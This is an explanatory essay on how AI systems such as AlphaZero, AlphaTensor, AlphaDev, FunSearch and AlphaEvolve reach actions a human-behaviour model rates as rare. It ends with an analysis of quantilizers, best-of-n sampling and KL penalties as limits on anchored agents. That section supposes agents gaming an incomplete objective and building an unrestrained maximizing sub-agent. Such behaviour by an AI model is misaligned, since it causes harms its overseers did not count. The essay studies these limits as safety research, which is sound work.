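AlphaZero's middle game caused more excitement than its openings. It became known for giving up pieces for no immediate return, and for pushing the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, towards the enemy king early in the game. Chess players had long used both ideas, but AlphaZero stood out for how readily it used them. It is hard to say how unusual this was, because McGrath and colleagues leave middle-game themes out of their comparison with human games.

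AlphaZero's sacrifices don't come from unusual piece values. Estimates of how much each type of piece contributed to its evaluation converged on roughly the values that beginners learn. AlphaZero evidently gives pieces about the same average value as people do, but evaluates particular positions differently.

Some of these disagreements were mistakes. A surprising sacrifice may work against one opponent and still be unsound. Kramnik examined random samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero. The version with 64,000 training steps beat the 32,000-step version partly through long-term sacrifices that the weaker version underestimated. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted the same kind of sacrifice, defended well and won with its extra material.

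*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), describes in detail some of the sacrifices that the mature program chose. In one position, a grandmaster placed White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later in the line it calculated, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight (nine points for six, by the usual count) and continues developing. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White stands better after a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

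Provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, and a model of human play might well give the bishop's first move a fair probability. But few people would consider the queen sacrifice, and without it the first move loses much of its purpose. In another example, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue their attack on the king. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slow and gives up the pressure on the king. Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

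### Teaching the ideas to world champions

The examples come from an experiment in which Schut and colleagues tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line consistently scored higher.

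To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked it and could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than grandmaster games did. Positions that illustrated the surviving concepts became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

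Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's intended continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved. One went from 0 to 5 out of 12, while the one with the highest initial score went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

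The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but leaves more room for luck. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, and they call the study a proof of concept.

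Before the teaching, the champions found AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time, although the researchers had selected these positions because AlphaZero's ideas in them seemed foreign to human games. The champions are among the best players in the world and had plenty of time to think, so a model of typical players could give the same moves far lower probabilities. Some puzzles may also have been close to impossible even for the champions. On average, though, they found the moves far more often than 1 time in 10,000.

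### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Go professionals have done something similar on a much larger scale by studying with programs every day. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to score each move as 100% minus the difference in winning chances between KataGo's best move and the player's move. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

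In each game, one move is the first to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained. This move should come later as the database grows, because players have already tried more of the possible sequences. After 2016, it began to come earlier.

The most revealing result is about how good these new moves were. Before AlphaGo, the novel move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the disadvantage shrank to 0.09. Professionals who left known territory used to pay for it, and now they pay almost nothing. (Novelty here means a new sequence, which can come about through a quite ordinary move.)

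Shin and colleagues argue that players' improvement can't be explained entirely by memorising moves the programs had shown them. About 40% of all moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the other 60% rose too. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendation.

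These tests rule out exact copying of KataGo's best move, but not copying of its second choice or another program's top move. Using KataGo to grade people who train with KataGo and related programs is also somewhat circular, because players who picked up a mistake that the programs share would be scored as improving.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs were responsible, but a natural experiment provides better evidence. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Korean players who had no access to an open-source program of the AlphaZero type during military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that in another group's data, move quality began to rise when a free program appeared in early 2017 and levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained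 considerably more than older ones.

How much human play has changed depends on which evidence is used. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go, according to Gobet and Sala (2019) in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from 118,348 human games played since 1600. He focuses on the first two moves, one by each player. The year-to-year change in how often players chose each pair of moves rose steeply in 2018 but soon fell back to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, and openings had changed far more in the early twentieth century. Beheim argues that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, but not necessarily to those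 in 2016.

The two studies are compatible. The first two moves leave little room for novelty, and eight pairs of moves account for 90% of the games in Beheim's database. An early 3-3 invasion needs a stone on the 4-4 point first, so it doesn't show up in a measure of the first two moves. Beheim finds the same brief rise for moves three to five. He finds no new clusters on a map that compares whole openings to a depth of 50 moves, but that map sorts games largely by their first three moves and could easily miss a new corner sequence.

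His history also shows that human play was never a fixed standard. Professionals had been playing a particular eighth move in one opening more and more, with respectable results, until Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticized it in 1996. They stopped almost at once. A model trained on games from the early 1990s would give that move a substantial probability, while one trained on games from a few years later would give it almost none.

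*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes an analysis of 300 years of Go games, in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public, but it had been growing long before anyone could have learned from one.

### A model of human play for a given year

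Any estimate of how likely a human is to make a move should specify the period of play it covers. A low probability from a model of play before 2016 may be a poor guide to players who have since trained with programs, and an agent anchored to human games from 2015 would face different limits from one anchored to games from 2025.

KataGo's developers have released a second network that predicts human moves and could be used to measure the change. According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set it to imitate players of a chosen rank or professionals of a chosen year, back to 1800. A researcher could give it the same position with the year set to 2015 and then to 2020, and compare the probabilities it gives to an early 3-3 invasion. The published figure for move 37 seems to come from a model of amateurs, but this network could estimate how likely the professionals of 2015 were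 to play it. Nobody appears to have used the network to publish a measurement of the change.

Such a measurement could be unreliable because a single network covers all the years, so what it learned from recent games could raise its estimates for earlier ones. The network would also have to extrapolate in positions that arise only from openings people learned from programs, because professionals in 2015 hardly ever reached them. It would be safer to train separate networks on games from before and after 2016 and compare them on positions that were common in both periods.

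## How machine-discovered algorithms are built from small, likely steps

In Go and chess, researchers can estimate how likely a person was to choose a machine's move, because millions of recorded games show what people do in similar positions. There are no comparable records of people inventing algorithms. AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023), two DeepMind systems that found improved algorithms, also learned without human examples, so there is no model trained to imitate people that could estimate how likely their results were. Their successors FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) get their proposals from language models trained on human text and code, which are at least rough models of what people write. A result from either of these systems can be extremely unlikely to be proposed all at once, even though each step towards it is fairly likely.

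Experts also judge an algorithm differently from a Go move. Professionals had reasons to think that a fifth-line shoulder hit like move 37 gave away too much territory, whereas anyone can test a sorting routine and see that it works. An algorithm can still be alien to experts if they would have dismissed the idea behind it or can't explain why it succeeds. Other algorithms are of a kind experts understand, but are laborious to find because there are too many candidates to try by hand.

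### Matrix multiplication as a game

The schoolbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications but more additions. It still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can multiply two 4×4 matrices by treating each as a 2×2 matrix of blocks. Using the method again to multiply the blocks brings the total to 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Larger matrices can be split into blocks more times, which removes a larger share of the multiplications.

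Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such schemes into a game for one player. A fixed three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, Tₙ, represents the multiplication of two n×n matrices. A scheme with R multiplications is a way of writing this array as a sum of R simple ones:

Tₙ = Σ_{r=1}^{R} u⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ʳ⁾

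In each term, the vector u determines which entries of the first matrix to combine, v does the same for the second matrix, and w determines where in the answer to use the product of the two combinations. The player starts with Tₙ. On each move, the player picks three vectors and subtracts their outer product, u ⊗ v ⊗ w, from what is left. If nothing remains after R moves, those moves form a correct scheme with R multiplications. The player loses a point for each move. A player who runs out of moves before reaching zero loses further points, based on an upper bound on how many more moves the remainder would take.

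AlphaTensor plays this game with a version of AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network guides a tree search. The game has far more possible moves than Go. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, the three vectors for 4×4 matrices have 48 entries in total, so there are 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, ways to fill them in. A player who chose at random would make a particular move about once in 3 × 10¹⁴ tries, but a mathematician wouldn't choose at random, so this figure doesn't apply to one.

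AlphaTensor has too many possible moves to list, so its network proposes a sample and the search considers only those. The search therefore usually leaves out a move with a very low probability, whereas AlphaGo's search would only reach it late. To vary the proposals, Fawzi's group had AlphaTensor play in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. The same scheme looks different in each, and AlphaTensor needs to find it in only one.

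Fawzi and colleagues trained the network without showing it any human schemes. They made five million arrays with known solutions by picking random vectors and adding up their products, which is easier than starting with an array and finding the vectors. The network learned both by imitating these solutions and from its own games. This mixture worked much better than either kind of training alone, although the random arrays have different properties from Tₙ. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method along the way.

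In arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method needs. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Mathematicians had previously known only one, which applies Strassen's method twice.

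The 14,000 schemes suggest that experts had seen very little of this space, not that they had explored it and drawn the wrong conclusions. The 47-multiplication scheme seems better described as laborious than alien, because no expert had grounds for rejecting it and Fawzi's group knew of no earlier computer search that could handle the 4×4 case. It does have something alien about it, since it is a long list of sums and products with no explanation of why 47 multiplications are enough. People could also learn from some of AlphaTensor's output. The researchers noticed a pattern in its solutions to a related problem for sizes 3 to 6, extended it to every size and proved that it works with about half as many multiplications as earlier methods.

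### Sorting with one instruction fewer

AlphaDev searches for short programs in assembly language, the elementary instructions that a processor executes. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes this search as another single-player game, in which each move adds an instruction to the program. The evaluator runs the program so far on test inputs, such as three numbers in every possible order, and compares the output with the sorted list. It rewards correctness and either short length or measured speed. The player is again a relative of AlphaZero and starts without example programs.

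AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version. Its program for four numbers matched the best human version at 28 instructions, and its program for five used 42 instead of 46. The LLVM project's standard C++ library now includes routines based on these programs. They sort sequences of five elements up to 70% faster, but sequences of more than 250,000 elements only about 1.7% faster.

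Google DeepMind (2023) correctly presented the routines as better than those that scientists and engineers had honed over decades. Still, the idea that saved an instruction in the three-number sort is easy for a person to understand. Part of the standard routine computes the smallest of three numbers A, B and C, but an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B is enough. Mankowitz and colleagues also proved by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The search had to cover roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with shortcuts.

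Experiments by AlphaDev's developers give a reason to doubt that this discovery required AlphaDev. They built a simpler system, AlphaDev-S, that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. It never found the best routines when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a near-optimal program of the kind people already had, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths for sorting three, four and five numbers and used less computation. Small edits to the human routines were evidently enough to produce the improved ones. A programmer or an ordinary language model, asked to look for a redundant instruction, might well have found the saving for three numbers too.

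AlphaDev had a clearer advantage on routines that accept inputs of varying length, where AlphaDev-S got stuck on slower programs even from a good starting point. The human routine for up to four elements checks the length of the input and calls a separate routine for each length. For inputs of three or four elements, AlphaDev's version always sorts the first three, then uses a simplified routine to insert the fourth if there is one. The design is different, but programmers will recognize it, because adding one item at a time to a sorted list is among the first sorting methods students learn.

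### Cap sets from a language model

FunSearch works on problems where a program can quickly score a proposed solution. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n digits, and each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three points lie on a line if, in each place, their digits are all the same or all different. The problem is to find a cap set that is as large as possible.

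Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest previously known cap set had 496 of them, according to slides by Romera-Paredes. The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), puts the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

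FunSearch looks for a short Python function that gives each point a priority, instead of choosing the points directly. A fixed program then repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line, and the size of the finished set is the function's score. The search starts with a function that gives every point the same priority.

Codey, a Google language model for writing code, generates the proposals. The researchers did not train it on the problem. Each prompt contains two functions from FunSearch's database, the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the other version 1, and then the first line of a version 2, which Codey completes. The evaluator runs the new function, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise adds it to the database with its score. FunSearch then draws two functions for the next prompt, favouring high scores and short code.

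FunSearch divides its database into ten separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island. This shifts computation from stalled searches to better starting points.

Unlike AlphaTensor's network, Codey does not change during the search; only its prompt does. Codey may be extremely unlikely to write a function that produces a record cap set when the prompt contains only the trivial starting function, but fairly likely to write one when the prompt contains two functions that already produce large sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe its useful suggestions as ones that "marginally improve over existing ones".

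### Five edits at 1 in 100

Suppose a result needs five specific edits to a program, and the language model proposes each with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability that a single sample contains all five is (1/100)⁵, so one-shot sampling takes about 10 billion tries on average. If each edit raises the score, the search can keep the first one when it appears and look for the second from there. Each edit then takes about 100 tries, so all five take about 500.

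For steps with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, one-shot sampling takes about 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) tries, and selecting after every step takes about 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ. Each edit in the example has a surprise of 4.6 nats, so the five together have 23. The number of tries grows exponentially with the total surprise in one-shot sampling, but in stepwise search it depends mostly on the least likely step. If four of the edits had a probability of 1 in 10 and the fifth had 1 in 10,000, the result would take 100 million tries in one shot and 10,040 in steps.

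The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that FunSearch takes two days on 15 graphics processors to generate and test two million programs, at a cost of $800 to $1,400. At that rate, 500 tries would take less than a minute, while 10 billion would take 27 years and cost at least $4 million.

The calculation assumes that each edit helps by itself. If two of the five edits help only together, the search has to find both in one draw, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

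| Which edits raise the score | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each of the five by itself | 500 |
| Three by themselves, two only together | 10,300 |
| Two by themselves, three only together | about 1 million |
| Only all five together | 10 billion |

Keeping some programs that are no better than their parents does not help much. Suppose half of all edits leave the score unchanged, and the database keeps all the resulting programs and draws from them evenly. The right first edit makes up 1% of all edits, so about one in fifty of these programs contains it. Drawing such a program and then making the right second edit takes about 50 × 100 = 5,000 tries, half as many as waiting for both edits at once. If the first edit lowers the score, the search is even less likely to build on it.

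AlphaDev-S probably got stuck on the variable-length routines because changing one routine per length into a shared routine takes many edits, and a half-converted program presumably sorts some inputs wrongly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch runs can also stall when few small changes lead to anything better, which is why FunSearch uses islands. Two of five runs with the full system solved the hardest version of a test problem, compared with none of five with a single island, though that is too few runs to show much on their own.

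Selection also fails when intermediate steps earn no score. A proof checker, for example, only accepts or rejects a proof. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to give partial credit. (Language models trained with reinforcement learning have since reached mathematical results in other ways.) FunSearch is much better suited to problems that involve satisfying as many conditions as possible, since each extra condition satisfied raises the score.

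When a problem has no natural partial credit, people may have to invent it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. In the example's terms, they were breaking a step with a probability of 1 in 10 billion into steps of 1 in 100. The probability that a language model gives to an edit doesn't reflect this considerable human contribution.

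### How rare the cap set was in a single draw

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record, in 4 out of 140 runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report using on the order of a million samples from the language model to get their results. If each of the 140 runs used a million, FunSearch succeeded once per 35 million samples, which roughly corresponds to a surprisal of 17 nats for the language model.

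That figure is an average over all the prompts that the search produced, and most of them probably contained functions that were far from a solution. With the right two functions in the prompt, the final step must have been more likely than 1 in 35 million. Getting the result in one shot from the original prompt, with its trivial function, was presumably much less likely than that, and the probability could be lower by many orders of magnitude.

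The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* includes a direct test of one-shot sampling on a related problem. An admissible set is a collection of vectors that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. In the hardest version that FunSearch solved completely, a full set has 3,003 vectors. In five runs of up to 2.5 million programs each, FunSearch found a full set twice. A version that drew all its programs from the original prompt never found a full set in five runs, and its best sets were much smaller on average.

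If those five runs each used all 2.5 million programs, they made 12.5 million independent draws without a success. The one-shot probability is then below about 1 in 4 million with 95% confidence, a surprise of at least 15 nats. This limit applies to the total probability of all programs that would have produced a full set, not just to that of one particular long program. The failures alone can't show whether the probability is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10³⁰.

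The full system needed about two million programs to find the same set. Given the functions in the prompt at the time, no step can have been much rarer than one in a few million, and most were probably far more likely. A limit on how improbable each step may be would therefore allow results that are almost impossible in one draw, which affects the safety bounds on anchored agents.

### What the human prior contributed

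Results in the supplement suggest that a model of human code helped the search, even though the goal was to find something that no person had found. The researchers replaced the language model with random changes to the code, such as inserting or deleting an arithmetic operation. They tuned these changes by looking at FunSearch's best programs, so that the random version could in principle reproduce them. Even after more than 50 million programs, every random run was at least 240 vectors short of the full set. With the language model, two runs found the full set after about a twentieth as many programs.

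StarCoder, an open language model with 15 billion parameters, did slightly worse than Codey and never found the full set, but its best sets still improved on the previous record for a related bound. So the search doesn't seem to need an exceptional model, though it benefits greatly from one that has learned how people write programs.

The human prior may also have made the search more likely to find symmetric solutions. In a smaller version of the problem, three of five runs found a full admissible set, and all three sets had the same type of symmetry, which fewer than 1% of full sets have. If the search had been equally likely to find any full set, the chance of all three having this symmetry would have been less than one in a million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the result to the search's bias towards short programs and to the language model's tendency to write code that shares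 traits with human code.

The researchers discovered the symmetry by reading one of the programs. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made larger problems feasible. FunSearch had already raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets (the factor by which the largest one grows per added dimension, in the long run) from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. Most of the improvement therefore came from the researchers and the program together. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remains.

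The 512-point cap set was even easier to understand. Its priority function depends on whether digits at the same distance from either end of the list are equal. With this hint, the researchers wrote a direct construction of the set and found its ideas "strikingly similar" to those of the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is optimal in six dimensions. Finding the new set took a lot of work, but experts had known such ideas for decades.

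The same holds for FunSearch's rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, when each item has to go into a bin as soon as it arrives. A standard rule, best fit, always chooses the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rules do this only if the item would fill the bin almost completely, and otherwise usually choose a bin with more space, because small gaps tend to stay empty. On a simulated test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. A person could easily have thought of the idea, though writing a formula that works this well would have taken a lot of trial and error.

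### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve is a more general version of the same loop. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes to the code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. Selection also depends on properties such as program length, so that the database doesn't fill up with near-copies of one program.

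*AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's language models rewrote a program that searches for such schemes by numerical optimization, and the improved program found this one. Google DeepMind (2025) says the rewriting started from a minimal skeleton and took 15 mutations, which changed the optimization method, the starting values, the measure of error and the settings to try. Nobody has published the probabilities of these mutations, but if each were 1 in 100, sampling all 15 at once would take an average of 10³⁰ tries, and selecting them one at a time would take 1,500.

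The language models' prior applied to the search program, not to the 48-multiplication scheme it found. A human-derived model can therefore give every edit to the program a fair probability and still lead to a result to which it assigns no probability. The numerical search that produced the final numbers does not imitate people, so the scheme, like AlphaTensor's schemes, has no probability under a model of human behaviour.

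The paper calls the scheme the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The qualifier "in this setting" is necessary because AlphaTensor had already reached 47 multiplications, but only modulo 2. A participant in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* objects that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed before, but adds that they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Such methods typically rely on ab being equal to ba, which is true for numbers but not for blocks of a larger matrix. The new scheme matters because it can be applied recursively. Each level uses 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, which adds up to about 10% for matrices of size 1,024 when the recursion runs all the way down.

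Mario Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab, called the paper "quite spectacular" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Still, the result seems to have required long work more than unfamiliar ideas. The 15 mutations changed things that machine-learning engineers adjust every day. The scheme may be as hard to explain as AlphaTensor's, but mathematicians had studied schemes of this kind since 1969. AlphaTensor could use only coefficients from a small fixed set, and Fawzi and colleagues had warned that this might make it miss efficient schemes. So people knew where to look but lacked a good enough search program.

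Other groups have since built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, using language models that anyone can download. This supports the impression from StarCoder that the loop matters more than having the best model. The comparison somewhat favours CodeEvolve, because its developers knew which problems had room for improvement and what score to aim for.

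AlphaEvolve has also contributed to results other than record-breaking constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how another group used it to establish new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. A checker would only accept or reject a proof of such a limit, but these proofs often depend on finding a finite object with extreme properties, and a program can score how extreme each candidate is. If the group used AlphaEvolve to find such an object, the program could score partial progress at every step of the search, and the rest of the proof was ordinary mathematics.

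## What tying an agent to human behaviour costs when the best action is rare

Unlike AlphaGo, an anchored agent can't freely override its model of human behaviour, so a low prior can stop it from taking an action it has correctly identified as best. The size of the loss depends on the rule that ties the agent to its base distribution. The simplest case is a single decision in which the highest-scoring action has a prior of 1 in 10,000.

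### The quantilizer's ceiling

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, as a design for agents whose instructions leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let p(a) be the prior of action a. The agent ranks all actions by score and goes down the list until the priors of the actions so far add up to q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their priors. Each has a probability of p(a)/q, except that the last one gets less if its prior takes the sum past q. Every other action has a probability of zero. The agent's probability π(a) therefore satisfies,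 for every action,

π(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that the score fails to count, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ_a π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a p(a) c(a)

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The designers don't need to know what the hidden costs are, as long as the base distribution keeps them low on average.

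By the first inequality, an action with a prior of 0.0001 has a probability of at most 0.0001/q. Even if it is by far the best action, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most one time in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most one time in 100. Giving the action an even chance requires lowering q to 0.0002, which loosens the cost bound to a factor of 5,000. Making it certain requires q = 0.0001, which loosens the bound to a factor of 10,000.

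This ceiling is sometimes useful. An agent might achieve a high score by building a second agent that maximizes the score without restraint, and MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. If people would delegate this way one time in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 1,000, and the same tenfold limit applies to brilliant moves that people rarely make.

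No rule can both make an agent certain to take the rare action and guarantee that its expected hidden harm stays below 10,000 times the human average. People take the action only once in 10,000 times, but it could account for all the hidden harm in human behaviour. Taking it once would then do 10,000 times the average harm, and an agent that always takes it would do that much every time, however its designers arrived at the choice. Taylor proved the general version of this result. *When to use quantilization* explains that once designers fix how far any action's probability may rise above its prior, no strategy achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing.

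### When the rare action is worth a looser bound

How much score the quantilizer loses depends on the other actions near the top of the list. If the second-best action has a prior of 30%, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it 99% of the time and the best action 1% of the time, so on average it loses 99% of the difference between their scores. That loss is large if the rare action is a cure and the second-best does nothing, but close to zero if the two are about equally good.

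The choice of q becomes all or nothing when a single rare action stands out. Say it scores G and everything else scores 0. For any q from 0.0001 to 1, the expected score is 0.0001G/q and the hidden cost could be as high as k/q, so the agent is sure of a result, on average, of at least

(0.0001G − k)/q

If G is more than 10,000 times k, the numerator is positive and the best q is 0.0001, which makes the rare action certain; if G is less, the best q is 1, which is plain imitation. *When to use quantilization* finds more generally that imitation is best for many score functions, and that quantilizing is useful when fairly common actions do much better than average, so the method is a poor fit for a lone action at 1 in 10,000.

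The bound also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Carey extends it to allow hidden benefits of up to c per action, which raises the worst case for q = 0.0001 from 10,000k to 10,000k + 9,999c. The worst case grows because, if nearly everything people do has a hidden benefit of c, their average can look acceptable even though one action in 10,000 is catastrophic. If hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

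A quantilizer that learns from recordings can also miss a rare action because nobody recorded it. In his experiments, Carey had only recordings of people performing a task, not direct access to the base distribution. His quantilizers ranked the recordings by score and imitated the best fraction. For a pinball video game, he used 380 recordings. A strategy that people use in one game out of 10,000 has less than a 4% chance of appearing in a collection that small, and the top 0.0001 of a collection contains a whole recording only if the collection has at least 10,000.

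### Drawing samples until the action appears

Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that an action with a prior of 0.0001 is among them is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled each time, the chance of drawing it at least once reaches 50% after about 6,900 samples and 99% after about 46,000. After 10,000 samples it is only 63%, because common actions can be drawn many times before the rare one is drawn once.

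Best-of-n also limits the expected hidden cost to at most n times that of the base distribution, because it can choose an action only if that action appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's prior. For an even chance of choosing the rare action, the factor is about 6,900, somewhat worse than the quantilizer's 5,000.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this kind of selection takes a lot of computation for a small gain. Ten thousand samples provide about 13 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number required. An action with a prior of one in a million takes nearly 700,000 samples for an even chance of drawing it at least once. A commenter on the essay suggests training a second model on the selected samples, which would avoid repeating the whole search for every decision. The problem hardly arises for a single Go move,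 since an agent can score all 250 or so legal moves and look up their priors, but it is serious for plans, proofs and programs, which are too numerous to list.

### How a KL penalty treats a rare action

A KL-regularized agent has no fixed ceiling on an action's probability. It pays for departing from the base distribution, and a large enough reward can cover the price. If r(a) is the reward of an action and β is the coefficient on the penalty, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

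J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β · Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a))

The second sum is the KL divergence of π from p. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = p(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_b p(b) · exp(r(b)/β)

Solving this for r(a) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β · Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the optimum.

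Under this policy, the odds of one action over another start at the ratio of their priors and grow by a factor of about 2.7 for every β of extra reward. If all the other actions have the same reward, the rare action starts at odds of 1 to 9,999 and needs a reward advantage of β times ln 9,999, or 9.2β, to reach an even chance. This matches the action's surprise of 9.2 nats.

The table compares what each rule needs to reach a given chance of taking the rare action. The last column again assumes that all the other actions have the same reward.

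| Chance of taking the action | Quantilizer's q | Quantilizer's cost factor | Samples in best-of-n | Reward advantage under a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 4.6β |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 6,900 | 9.2β |
| 99% | 0.000101 | 9,900 | 46,000 | 13.8β |

The quantilizer and best-of-n use only the ranking of actions, so they take the best action equally often whether it is slightly better than the rest or a thousand times better. The KL-regularized agent responds to the size of the advantage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can raise an action's probability by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 5 × 10⁸ for β = 0.05. If rewards are unbounded, this factor is too, and the agent's harm can't be bounded in advance.

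A similar-looking but riskier rule is to score each action as r(a) + β ln p(a) and always take the one with the highest score. *When to use quantilization* warns that agents with mixed objectives of this kind tend to settle on a single action. If the alternative has a prior of one half, the agent never takes the rare action while its advantage is below 8.5β and always takes it above that. At that threshold, the worst-case cost factor jumps from 2 to 10,000. Carey notes that where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, any exact action has a prior of zero and the factor is infinite. By contrast, the KL penalty in J applies to the whole policy, so the optimum always keeps some randomness.

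### The most a KL penalty can cost

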